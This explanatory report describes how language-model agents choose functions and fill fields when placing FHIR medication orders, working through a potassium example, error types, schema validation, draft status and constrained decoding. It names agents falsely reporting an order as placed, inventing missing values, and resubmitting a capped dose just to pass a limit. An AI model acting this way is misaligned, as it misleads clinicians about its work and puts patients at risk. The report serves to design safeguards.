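# Language models that place medication orders: errors in choosing functions and filling fields, and the checks that catch them

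## How a language model places a medication order

A medication order is an entry in a patient's record that tells hospital or pharmacy staff which drug to supply and what dose the patient should receive, by what route and how often. Clinicians write most orders in the electronic health record (EHR), the software they also use to read charts and test results. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, so on its own it can suggest an order but cannot place one. Developers can give the model functions to call, including one that creates an order in the EHR. A model that works towards a goal by calling a function, reading the response and then choosing the next call is usually called an "agent".

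In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post on the blog of the EHR vendors' trade association, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) call the move from recommending an action to executing a sequence of actions the critical shift. A clinician can ignore a bad recommendation, but a bad order stays in the record, looking like any other order, until someone stops it or carries it out.

### The function call

A function call, or tool call, is a structured request that the model writes and other software runs. *Function calling*, OpenAI's developer guide, divides the exchange into five steps. Applied to a medication order, the steps are as follows.

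1. The application, meaning the software that a hospital or vendor has built around the model, sends the model the clinician's request together with a list of function descriptions. Each description gives the function's name, an explanation of when to use it, and a schema: a formal account of the fields a call must have and the type of value each one accepts.
2. The model replies with a call. It names one function and gives a value for each field.
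3. The application reads the call and runs the matching code, for instance the code that creates an order in the EHR.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes either another call or a final answer to the clinician.

At step 2 the model chooses which function to call, if any (function selection), and what value to put in each field, such as patient, drug, dose and unit (parameter filling). A single reply can contain several calls, so it may create several orders.

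Developers can make these choices easier for the model. OpenAI suggests offering it fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy tends to be higher with a short list. It also advises against asking the model to fill in anything the application already has. An EHR, for example, could take the patient's identity from the chart the clinician has open, which would remove one field the model could get wrong.

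Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." It receives a function's description and whatever result the application returns, but never the function's code. Because the application stands between the call and the record, it can inspect a call before running it and refuse. But the model has no information about the record except the responses it gets, so a missing or misleading response will leave it with a wrong account of what it has ordered. The final answer to the clinician is ordinary text, and nothing in the loop forces it to agree with the calls the model made.

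### Reading from the record and writing to it

Most commercial EHRs support FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that lets outside programs read and write health records. FHIR divides a record into typed entries called resources, such as Patient, Observation (a blood test result, for example) and MedicationRequest (a drug order). A program reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request, the same commands a web browser uses to load a page and submit a form.

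*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated health record built on this standard. It gives each agent nine functions. Six search the record for patients, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and procedures. The other three create entries for vital signs, medication orders and procedures. On every turn, the agent must send a GET request, send a POST request or finish.

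A GET reads the record without changing it. If an agent reads the wrong patient's blood test, no one else has anything to act on until the agent writes an order. A POST that creates an order is a write action, and other people and programs will treat its result as an instruction. FHIR allows an order's status to change later to cancelled, stopped or entered-in-error, but this can't undo a dose that a nurse has already given, and an order marked "stat", for immediate attention, may leave very little time to cancel it. Roberts and Kowalczyk observe that, by contrast, many steps in administrative work such as referral intake and prior authorisation (getting an insurer's approval before treatment) are reversible, which is part of why they consider them sensible early targets for agents.

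HL7, the standards body that maintains FHIR, defines the FHIR resource for an order in *Resource MedicationRequest* as a request for both the supply of a medication and the instructions for administering it. HL7 avoided the names "prescription" and "order" so that one resource could be used in both hospital wards and outpatient clinics. Each MedicationRequest covers a single medication. Related resources have similar names but different effects: MedicationDispense records that a pharmacy supplied a drug, MedicationAdministration that the patient received it, and MedicationStatement that someone reports the patient is taking it. If an agent writes a MedicationStatement when the clinician wanted an order, the entry is valid but the patient does not get the drug.

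Oystehr's *Create a new MedicationRequest*, part of the documentation for a platform for building health-record software, includes a sample call that shows what the model has to write. The call identifies a patient, a prescriber and a drug, sets the status to "active" and the intent to "order", and gives high blood pressure as the reason. The dosage is a line of free text, "Take one tablet daily as directed." This is enough for a valid request because FHIR Release 4 makes the dosage field optional.

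Many of the values in such a call are clinical codes, standard identifiers that let computer systems exchange data even when their wording differs. In the United States, National Drug Codes (NDC) identify drug products down to the manufacturer and package, while RxNorm gives drugs standard names and identifiers regardless of manufacturer. LOINC identifies laboratory tests, and SNOMED CT identifies clinical concepts, from diagnoses to referrals. In Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the NDC for replacement potassium is 40032-917-01, the LOINC code for a blood potassium test is 2823-3 and the SNOMED code for an orthopaedic surgery referral is 306181000000106. Few clinicians could spot a wrong digit in any of these. Hospitals also have their own abbreviations ("MG" for magnesium, in one task) and their own lists of preferred drugs, so Jiang and colleagues supply the codes with each task, as a hospital's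 EHR administrators would, rather than relying on the model's memory.

### The path of an order through a hospital

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that sets conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients, lists what an order must contain in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015). Every order needs the patient's name, the date and time, the drug name, the dose, frequency and route, and the prescriber's name. Where they apply, it also needs the patient's age and weight, the dose calculation, the exact strength or concentration, the quantity or duration, and specific instructions for use. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised many other parts of the manual but not this list. The list requires much more than FHIR does, so software can accept an order that doesn't meet the hospital's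 rules.

A clinician first picks the drug and fills in the details. The EHR compares the new order with the rest of the chart and may show alerts, typically for drug interactions, duplicate therapy or an unusual dose. Clinicians override many of these alerts. The clinician then signs the order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to promptly date, time and authenticate every order. Standing orders, which let staff start a drug under a protocol agreed beforehand, also need a practitioner's authentication, though it may come later.

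Except in emergencies, a pharmacist reviews the order before the pharmacy releases the first dose. CMS expects the pharmacist to check that the drug, dose, frequency and route are appropriate, and to look for duplicate treatment, interactions, allergies and other contraindications. Before giving the drug, a nurse confirms the "five rights": right patient, medication, dose, route and time. The nurse should also notice a documented allergy or an unsafe dose, but these bedside checks mostly compare the drug in hand with the order. CMS warns that errors still occur when staff strictly follow the five rights, for example when the prescribing was wrong.

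Long before language models, physician ordering produced more medication errors than any other stage of this path. Two hospital studies from 1995, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites in *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, attributed 39–49% of medication errors to physician ordering, 26–38% to nursing administration, 11–12% to transcription and 11–14% to pharmacy dispensing. AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) says electronic records have since prevented some ordering and transcription errors, but that such errors persist.

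An agent takes over order entry and also brings back something like transcription, the step in which a clerk used to read a paper prescription and work out what the doctor meant. If a clinician tells an agent to "restart his home blood pressure tablets", the agent must find out which tablets and what dose, then fill in the order's fields.

Clinicians see alerts on the order-entry screen. An agent that places an order with a POST request bypasses that screen, so alerts can be lost unintentionally. The hospital's interface setup determines whether the checks run at all and whether their output reaches the agent, a clinician or nobody.

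The signature matters most. A MedicationRequest can have the status "draft", and a hospital can arrange for a draft order to have no effect until an authorised clinician signs it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised agents that work this way, drafting an order and queuing it for sign-off. If the hospital instead lets the agent create orders that are active at once, the agent in effect signs them too. FHIR allows either design. Release 4 accepts a device as the requester of an order, and HL7's working draft of the next release also lets a request name a device, "for example, an AI system", as the source of its information. According to the same draft, a MedicationRequest is an authorisation and not necessarily something to act on by itself. The federal rule on authentication is stricter, since it requires a practitioner to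 authenticate the order whatever the software permits.

The pharmacist still reviews the order and the nurse still gives the drug, unless the hospital provides an agent with functions for those steps too. But both work from the order, so they may see no reason to question a sensible drug at a sensible dose ordered for the wrong patient. In an emergency, the patient may get the first dose before the pharmacist reviews the order.

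### Kinds of error

An agent can fail at several points in this process, and a check that stops one failure may miss another, so it helps to distinguish seven errors.

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Wrong function | Calls a function that does something other than what the task requires, such as recording a drug as taken when the clinician wanted it ordered |
| Wrong value | Calls the right function with an incorrect patient, drug, dose, unit, route or time |
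| Skipped precondition | Places an order without a check that must come first, such as reading the latest blood test |
| Unneeded order | Orders a drug that the patient's condition or the clinician's instructions do not call for |
| Missing order | Fails to place an order that the task requires |
| False completion | Reports an order as placed although it never submitted the call |
| Duplicate order | Creates a second order for treatment that an existing order already covers |

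Some of these errors overlap. Every false completion is also a missing order, and it is worse than a plain omission because it gives the clinician a reason not to look. An agent that skips a precondition can still place the correct order by luck. If it orders potassium for every patient without reading any blood tests, it will be right for those whose potassium is low. A grader who checks only the final order will miss this error. Finding it requires examining the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's calls, the responses and the final answer.

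AHRQ's definition of a medication error covers both acts and omissions, at any step from prescribing the drug to the patient receiving it. It includes errors that cause no harm. For example, if a clinician prescribes the wrong dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and a pharmacist notices before dispensing it, AHRQ still counts the prescription as an error.

### The NCC MERP scale of harm

A separate scale from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) sorts medication errors into nine categories by outcome. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that did not reach the patient. Category C errors reached the patient but caused no harm. Category D errors reached the patient and required either monitoring to confirm that there was no harm or an intervention to prevent harm. Errors in the next three categories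 may have contributed to temporary harm that required intervention (E), temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay (F), or permanent harm (G). Category H errors required an intervention to keep the patient alive, and category I errors may have contributed to the patient's death.

The council counts an error of omission as reaching the patient, so a missing order cannot be a B. The letter depends on what happened to the patient, which may have little to do with the size of the mistake. A tenfold overdose is a B if a pharmacist intercepts it and may be an I if a nurse gives the dose. No patient receives anything in a simulated health record, so anyone who applies the scale to a simulated order has to estimate the harm it would have done.

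## A potassium order: choosing the function and filling the fields

Muscles and the heart need a fairly steady level of potassium in the blood, roughly 3.5 to 5.0 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L) in adults. Too little or too much can disturb the heartbeat, and a very high level can stop the heart. Low potassium is common in hospital patients, and many hospitals have a written rule for correcting it. Anyone can use such a rule to work out what the order should contain and check an agent's order against it.

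### From the request to the call

Jiang and colleagues included a dosing rule in one test task for their simulated health record: for every 0.1 mEq/L that the patient's potassium is below 3.5, order 10 mEq of potassium by mouth. The rule is for testing software and is not medical advice. A clinician treating a real patient would also consider kidney function and other drugs, usually split a large dose, and repeat the blood test.

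Suppose a clinician asks an agent to check a patient's latest potassium and replace it if it is low. Along with the request, the application sends the current time, the codes for the blood test and the drug, and the dosing rule. The agent should then take these steps.

1. Send a GET request for the patient's potassium results, using the patient's record number and the test code 2823-3.
2. Find the newest result in the response. In this example it is 2.8 mEq/L.
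3. Compare 2.8 with 3.5. The level is low, so the rule requires an order. At 3.5 or above, the agent should order nothing.
4. Work out the dose: (3.5 − 2.8) / 0.1 × 10 = 70 mEq.
5. Send a POST request that creates the order.
6. Tell the clinician what it ordered and why.

In simplified form, the call at step 5 looks like this:

```
function:   medicationrequest.create
patient:    S1234567
drug code:  40032-917-01
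dose:       70
unit:       mEq
route:      oral
timing:     once, 2023-11-13 10:15
status:     active
```

The record number is made up, and a real FHIR request nests these values several layers deep. The potassium result, 2.8, does not appear in the call. FHIR has optional fields that can link an order to the test result that prompted it, but if the agent leaves them empty, a pharmacist has to look up the blood test and redo the calculation to check the dose of 70.

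Recent models usually get this order right. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues ran six models on a corrected version of the tests (*World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, July 2026). On 30 potassium tasks where the patient needed an order, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 97%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 93% and the much older GPT-4o 47%. However, the instructions spelled out the rule and both codes. Mantravadi and colleagues warn that real clinical documentation is less explicit, so scores like these probably overstate how ready the models are for a hospital.

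### Choosing the function

The agent must choose a function before filling in any fields, and clinicians' wording can make the right choice unclear. "She's on 20 of potassium a day" could be a fact for the record or an instruction to continue the drug on the ward. If the clinician wanted it continued and the agent only records it, the patient may miss her potassium. If the clinician was describing what she took at home and the agent places an order, she may get a drug that someone had decided to stop.

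"Repeat the potassium in the morning" is worse, because it could mean another blood test or another dose. If an agent orders the drug, the patient gets a second 70 mEq before anyone has checked the effect of the first.

An agent can also make errors when changing an existing order. Suppose the patient has an order for 40 mEq and the clinician says "make that 70". If the agent creates a new order and leaves the old one in place, the patient could get 110 mEq. Jiang and colleagues' nine functions can search for medication orders and create them, but none of them changes or cancels one, so an agent with only those functions could not carry out this instruction properly.

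The model also has to find the old order. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that this can be hard because hospitals store the same clinical fact in different types of resource and fill in optional fields inconsistently. For example, some medication orders point to a separate entry for the drug, while others contain the drug's details. In an earlier benchmark that they build on, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered about 50% of questions about hospital records correctly, and agents often searched the wrong type of resource. Knorr and colleagues reached 77% with the smaller Qwen3-8B by training it on one FHIR server, which suggests that much of the difficulty is learning local conventions.

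#### More functions, and more similar ones

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known general test of function calling. The test covers single calls, several calls at once, longer tasks, and requests for which the model should call nothing. The leading models of the time did well on single calls but less well on tasks that needed memory or many steps. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, a third-party tracker, listed 56 model variants on the current version of the test, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The top entry dated from April, so it may not reflect the best models of December 2026. The scores also don't measure how often models choose the wrong function, because multi-turn and agentic tasks make up 70% of the total and requests that need no call make up only 10%.

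Babu and Iyer (2026) measured function selection more directly in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. They gave four models 102 office tasks involving calendars, email and files, and varied how many of 100 functions the models could see. Some functions were deliberately similar to the correct one, such as a function that creates a calendar event when the task was to move an existing event. With all 100 visible, the models completed 83% of tasks and made an average of 1.25 wrong calls per task. When software showed them only the function they needed next, they completed 99% and made almost no wrong calls.

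Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the full list, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also completed every task, but it made 1.10 wrong calls per task and sometimes took an action, such as sending or deleting something, too early. A wrong call followed by the right one does little harm in a mock calendar, but in a health record it could leave an extra order.

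Shortening the list did not help by itself. When Babu and Iyer showed the models only the five functions whose descriptions best matched the task, completion fell to 61%, because word matching can keep plausible wrong functions and drop the one the model needs. For the 99% result, the software showed only the next function. To do that, it needed the goal and each function's requirements in advance, which left the model little to choose. A hospital could program this for a fixed potassium protocol, but doing it for any request a clinician might type would be much harder.

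Accuracy also fell in two studies cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), as the list of functions grew or as similar functions were added to it. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which concerns longer descriptions of skills, identifies similarity between the options as the main cause of the decline. If that also holds for health records, a model could choose wrongly even from a short list. FHIR's four medication resources, for example, have similar names and are easy to confuse.

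#### Acting or not acting

Sometimes the agent should not call any function. If the patient's potassium is 3.6, the rule requires no order, and if the record has no recent result, the agent should say so or ask whether to order a test.

In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested in November 2026 whether models decline requests that no available function can serve. They gave nine open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, a list of 157 functions for medical imaging and biomedical research. No function could serve 307 of the requests. Qwen3.8-27B declined only 41% of these with its reasoning mode off. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, with reasoning on, declined the most, at 97%, but it also made no call for 36.5% of the complete requests that it should have served.

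The models had the most trouble when a function did the right job but took the wrong kind of input. On average, they declined only about half of these requests. A similar case in a hospital would be a request for a potassium infusion when the only available function orders tablets.

In clinical work, the decision to act also depends on having collected enough information. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tests this with 2,428 cases from general practice, in which an agent can ask the patient a question, examine, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Chen and colleagues first offered the models only diagnosis and treatment, then added the other actions in stages. Diagnostic accuracy fell at each stage, by up to 21 percentage points overall. Adding tests lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on average, and adding questions lowered it by 4.1.

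Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger set of actions. When an action was unavailable, they put the information it would have supplied into the opening description, so models with fewer actions had no less information. But an agent that must order tests itself won't have the result it needs if it orders the wrong test. Part of the fall is therefore probably a failure to collect information rather than confusion between actions. In the potassium example, the agent would treat the patient without reading the blood test.

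The same experiment included 201 patients who needed a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of these patients. GPT-5.4 failed to refer 51.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47.8%. Kimi K2.6 failed to refer only 40.3%, but it also failed to treat 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed. Referral norms differ between health systems, so another clinic might have scored some of these choices differently. But the test environment blocked actions that were out of sequence, such as treating before diagnosing, which prevented some mistakes the agents could make in a real record. All of these models are older than the best models of December 2026.

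### Filling the fields

Once the agent decides to create the order, it has seven fields to fill, and the dose also depends on the laboratory result. The table gives one realistic mistake for each field.

| Value | Correct | Wrong | How the model comes to write it | What it could do to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | S1234567 | S1234890 | Searches by surname and takes the wrong one of two matches | Someone with normal potassium gets 70 mEq, and the right patient gets none |
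| Drug code | 40032-917-01 | 40032-971-01 | Produces a code from memory instead of copying it from the context | The order fails, or it names a different product |
| Dose | 70 | 170 | Makes an arithmetic slip: 3.5 − 2.8 = 1.7 | Potassium may rise to a dangerous level, especially if the kidneys are weak |
| Unit | mEq | mg | Guesses a unit that is common for tablets | 70 mg of potassium chloride contains about 1 mEq, so the patient goes almost untreated |
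| Route | oral | intravenous | Copies the route from an earlier order in the chart | A fast infusion can stop the heart |
| Timing | once | four times a day | Fills a gap in the request with a common frequency | The patient could get 280 mEq in a day, which may be fatal |
| Status | active | completed | Confuses finishing its own task with the state of the order | The order looks finished, so the patient may get no potassium |
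| Laboratory value | 2.8, this morning | 2.1, yesterday | Takes the first result in the response without checking its date | The dose comes out at 140 mEq, twice what the rule requires |

All the wrong values here have the right data type, so they would pass a basic schema check. The correct status depends on the hospital. Where a clinician has to sign the order first, the status should be "draft", and setting it to "active" is a dangerous mistake.

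#### The wrong patient or the wrong result

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied agents that pick the right function but apply it to the wrong target. In June 2026 they ran five models, including versions of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on 60 office tasks that required working out, for example, which "Alex" to email or which meeting to move. The models never chose the wrong type of action, but with four of the six methods they acted on the wrong person or item in 24–26% of runs.

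Under those four methods, the agents made a mistake in 20% of runs when two people had the same name. When the right calendar event depended on timing, they chose a wrong one in 90–100% of runs. An agent that has to find the newest of several potassium results faces a similar problem, although laboratory results have exact times that software can sort.

The overall figure partly reflects the design, because those four methods required the agent to act even when nobody could have known which item the user meant. The other two let it stop and ask, and the wrong actions disappeared. But completed tasks also fell, from 74% when agents acted directly to 31.7% under the more permissive of the two. The published totals imply that in 60% of runs this agent stopped even though the available information identified one right answer. A clinician who had to answer that many questions might well go back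 to entering orders by hand.

A failed call can also lead an agent to the wrong record. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes household-device agents that responded to errors by trying arbitrary device identifiers, which risked reaching another user's device. An agent that guessed patient record numbers in the same way could place an order in the wrong patient's chart. Taking the patient's identity from the open chart, rather than from the agent, would prevent this.

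#### Misreading the response

Even with the right patient, the agent can misread the data returned from the record. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models in August 2026 by changing one part of a function call at a time. The tests made the descriptions of similar functions harder to tell apart, made requests vague, altered the returned data, or simulated faults such as a timeout. The models did well on unaltered calls, and their performance fell most when the returned data contained gaps, conflicts or misleading values.

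If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, they release potassium and the laboratory reports a level that is too high. An agent that reads 4.2 and misses the comment about the damaged sample will order no potassium for a patient whose true level is 2.8.

An empty response is another risk. Knorr and colleagues point out that one malformed search term can return no results without any error message. In Jiang and colleagues' record, for example, blood glucose from a finger-prick test is labelled "GLU", although clinicians often write "CBG". An agent that searches for "CBG" may conclude that nobody did the test. If it makes the same mistake with potassium, it has no level to calculate from and may not carry out the instruction to treat a low level.

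#### Invented codes

Clinical codes are especially hard for a model working from memory, because it can't work out the digits by reasoning. Mantravadi and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B by trial and error on a set of tasks, one of which required a SNOMED code. The model learned to create the right type of request but kept filling in codes for plausible-sounding things such as "medication administration". Every wrong code earned the same penalty, so the penalties didn't indicate whether the model was getting closer. Training on worked examples that contained the code worked better.

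Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones have memorised more codes. If the task does not supply the code, the agent can search the hospital's drug list instead of recalling it, but then it again has to choose between similar names. A search for "potassium" could return potassium chloride, potassium phosphate and losartan potassium, which is a blood pressure drug.

#### Values that nobody supplied

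Neither the clinician's request in the example nor the dosing rule specifies how often to give the potassium, so the agent has to supply the frequency. "Once" is a reasonable reading. Tzanis and Klontzas tested how models handle such gaps with 174 requests that left out a value the function required. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off invented the missing value in 62.1% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the language models on complete requests, did so in 27.6%.

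Qwen3.5-27B did much better when the request contained the values, putting 97.2% of them in the right place. A hospital that tested it only on complete requests would overestimate how well it handles a hurried instruction on the ward.

With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B invented the missing value in 54 of the 174 requests, half as many as with reasoning off. Across all models and configurations, 5.5–19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value, mostly a setting the user had not mentioned. Fewer than 1% of calls contained a value that violated the schema.

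Some models filled the gap with a value from elsewhere in the request. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B, with reasoning off, did this in 47 of the 174 cases. The text of the potassium task contains 3.5, 0.1, 10 and two codes, any of which a model could copy. A dose of 10 mEq would look ordinary to a pharmacist, but it is a seventh of what the rule requires.

These figures are limited evidence about medication orders. The functions ran research software, the models were small enough for one graphics card, and nobody had instructed them to ask about missing information. Tzanis and Klontzas also report that the models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly, but they counted a response as correct only if the model made the call and left the missing field blank. A model that asked the user for the value instead of making the call failed, although a clinician would want it to ask before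 ordering a drug.

Tzanis and Klontzas propose a different kind of agent, in which the model writes no text. Ordinary code lists the values that appear in the request or the schema, and the model picks from the list. If a required value is missing, the software prompts the user for it. Across 10,888 calls, these agents never invented a value. Such an agent would need a programmed rule to get from 2.8 to 70, because 70 is not in the request. It could not make up "four times a day", but it could still pick the 10 from the dosing rule and enter it as the dose.

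## Schema validation and enumerated fields: what they catch in the potassium order

Schema validation automatically checks that a call has every required field and that each value has the right type. An enumerated field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "oral" or "intravenous" for the route. The application can run both checks before the call reaches the record, and a hospital can add checks beyond the schema, such as a dose limit or a comparison with the patient's latest blood test.

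### Seven checks on one order

The correct order in the example was 70 mEq of potassium by mouth, once, for patient S1234567, whose latest potassium result was 2.8 mEq/L. The table applies seven checks to wrong versions of that order, starting with the simplest. It assumes the hospital accepts potassium doses only in mEq and allows at most 100 mEq by mouth in one dose or one day, a limit made up for this example.

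| Check | A wrong order it stops | A wrong order it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON, the text format of the call | A call that breaks off before its closing bracket | Any complete call |
| Required fields and types | No patient, or a dose of "seventy" | 170 mEq |
| Enumerated values | Status "placed", which is not on the list | Status "completed", which is |
| Patient and drug exist | Drug code 40032-971-01, if no product has it | Patient S1234890, who is a real patient |
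| Unit and dose limits | 70 mg, or 170 mEq | 70 mEq four times a day |
| Rules across fields | An oral product by the intravenous route, or a daily total of 280 mEq | 40 mEq once |
| Comparison with the chart | 40 mEq when the latest result calls for 70 | 70 mEq for another patient whose potassium is also 2.8 |

An agent may pick the wrong one of two patients with the same surname. The record number has the right format and belongs to a real person, the drug exists, and 70 mEq is under the limit. Each field is valid on its own, so only a comparison with the chart can stop the order. If the wrong patient's potassium is normal, the dosing rule requires no order and the software can refuse. If it is 2.8, like the intended patient's, the order passes every check in the table.

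A wrong dose that looks plausible passes nearly as many checks. If the agent uses yesterday's result of 3.1 instead of today's 2.8, the rule gives 40 mEq, an unremarkable dose. To catch the error, the software has to fetch the newest result and recalculate the dose, which it can do here because the potassium rule is explicit. For many drugs, the clinician chooses the dose by judgement, and software can only check the order against factors such as allergies, kidney function and existing orders. Recalculating also doesn't catch errors in the chart. A false result of 4.2 from a damaged blood sample would make the software's calculation wrong as well as the agent's.

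Dose limits sometimes block orders that follow the rule. For a patient whose potassium really is 2.1, the test rule gives 140 mEq, so a limit of 100 mEq blocks the order. A clinician ought to look at a result that low anyway, but someone has to notice that the order did not go through.

If the application rejects an order and returns "dose exceeds 100 mEq" to the model, the model may resubmit the order with a dose of 100 mEq, which passes the limit but has no basis in the chart. It is probably safer to let the model retry only after format errors, and to send orders that violate a clinical limit to a clinician.

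### What FHIR requires of an order

FHIR defines the structure of a MedicationRequest, but its rules do very little of this checking. The table gives the main rules that HL7 sets in Release 4 (version 4.0.1).

| Value | Mandatory? | What Release 4 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Yes | One of eight codes, including "draft", "active" and "completed" |
| Intent | Yes | One of eight codes, including "proposal" and "order" |
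| Drug | Yes | Any code or description; the list is only an example |
| Patient | Yes | A reference to a patient, or to a group of patients |
| Priority | No | One of four codes, from "routine" to "stat" |
| Requester | No | A reference to a practitioner, a device or several other types of requester |
| Dose | No | An amount or a range, with no list of units |
| Route | No | Any code or description; the list is only an example |
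| Timing | No | A schedule |

HL7's *BindingStrength* sets four grades of code list, ranging from closed lists to examples. If a field has a "required" list, the order must use a code from it. With an "extensible" list, the order may use another code if nothing on the list fits. A "preferred" list is a recommendation, and HL7 does not encourage developers to draw from an "example" list. In the table, only status, intent and priority have required lists.

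This, in simplified form, is therefore a valid Release 4 order:

```
status:      active
intent:      order
medication:  potassium
subject:     Patient/S1234567
```

The order has no dose, unit, route or timing, and it names the drug in plain text. Release 4 also has an optional true-or-false field, doNotPerform, which turns an order into an instruction not to give the drug. If an agent sets it to true by mistake, the order becomes an instruction not to give the potassium, and a type check misses the error because it accepts either value.

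HL7's *Dosage* describes a structure for dosage instructions with optional fields for the maximum dose at one time, over a period and over the patient's life. These fields are part of the order, so an agent that writes a dose of 170 can also write a maximum of 200. A useful limit therefore has to come from the hospital's own table.

HL7's validation guidance leaves several of the checks in the potassium example to local systems. It classes checks for duplicates, for references that lead nowhere and for a user's authority to act as "business rules" made outside the specification. Some servers, but not all, offer an operation that lists the faults in an order. HL7 also recommends being strict about what a program sends and lenient about what it accepts, and warns that a server can lose critical data if it refuses a whole record because of one bad field. Leniency makes sense for a server that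 receives old records from another hospital. For an agent's orders, the same advice means that the application, as the sender, should run the full set of checks before it sends the POST request.

A hospital or health service can set stricter rules in a profile, a set of extra requirements that validation software can also check. *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, from Britain's NHS, recommends that a first working system also require the date, the requester and the dosage instructions, among other fields. These requirements are closer to CMS's list of what a hospital order must contain. HL7's working draft of Release 6 keeps the same four mandatory fields and still gives only an example list for the drug, so hospitals will continue to need profiles.

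### "Draft" and "active"

"Draft" and "active" are both on the required list for status, so validation accepts either one, but their consequences differ. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023), part of Release 5, describes an active request as "actionable". A draft is not yet actionable, for instance because it still needs a signature or a check by decision support, the software that produces alerts about doses and interactions. A clinician or the EHR's alerts can catch a mistake in a draft before anyone prepares the drug, whereas a pharmacist or nurse may act immediately on a mistake in an active order.

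A hospital can take this choice away from the model by having the server set the status of everything an agent creates to "draft", whatever status the agent sent. It also has to deny the agent permission to change the status afterwards, or a second call could activate the draft. Every program that reads orders must also handle drafts correctly. A pharmacy system that displayed new MedicationRequests without filtering them by status would show the agent's drafts next to signed orders. Release 6 may complicate this, because in its working draft a request becomes actionable through a separate tag, a linked task or a particular workflow. A hospital that upgrades will need to recheck what its software treats as permission to act.

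Drafts have a risk of their own. If nobody signs the potassium order, the patient gets no potassium.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a malformed call, rather than rejecting the call afterward as validation does. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one based on those probabilities. In constrained decoding, software first uses the schema to rule out every token that could not continue a valid call. At the status field, for example, only tokens that can begin one of the eight permitted codes remain. But if the unit field accepts both "mEq" and "mg" and the model has written "m", both endings are still possible, and the choice depends on the model's probabilities. If "mg" is chosen instead of "mEq", the order will be for almost no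 potassium instead of a full dose.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies this method to function calls and guarantees that they match the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* likewise promises that the model will not omit a required field or produce a value outside an enumerated list. Anthropic supports only part of the schema language in this mode, as did OpenAI when it launched its version in 2024, according to Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*. A maximum dose written into the schema may therefore not restrict the model, so the application should also check the dose.

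In September 2026, Chavan (2026) tested five small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks for *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fit the schema, depending on the model; with constraints, all of them did. Constraints also improved some of the content. Two models that had written prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and scored zero on that task, got full marks with constraints.

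Other errors remained in a task that required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call under every condition, and its output was valid because the schema required only at least one call. An agent told to order potassium and a repeat blood test could similarly order only the drug. Under one form of constrained decoding, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and filled in every field, but the body of its email consisted of the numbers 1 to 5.

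Larger models have less to gain from constrained decoding because they seldom violate a schema. Even the fairly small models that Tzanis and Klontzas tested invented values far more often than they violated the schema, and constrained decoding would not have prevented most of those invented values.

Requiring a rigid format may also do some harm with the smallest models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the problem as "wrong answer, valid schema", which occurs when a model needs to write out intermediate steps and the format leaves no room for them. An agent that has to calculate a dose of 70 from a potassium level of 2.8 should finish the calculation before it starts the call, or leave it to code.

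### Required fields that force a guess

A strict schema can also cause wrong values. If a field is mandatory and the information isn't available, every valid call contains a guess.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by asking 13 models questions that had no answer. In one set, the models saw a social media post and how many likes and replies it had, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with required fields, including one for the public's mood. It never invented one when the same form offered "insufficient evidence" as an option.

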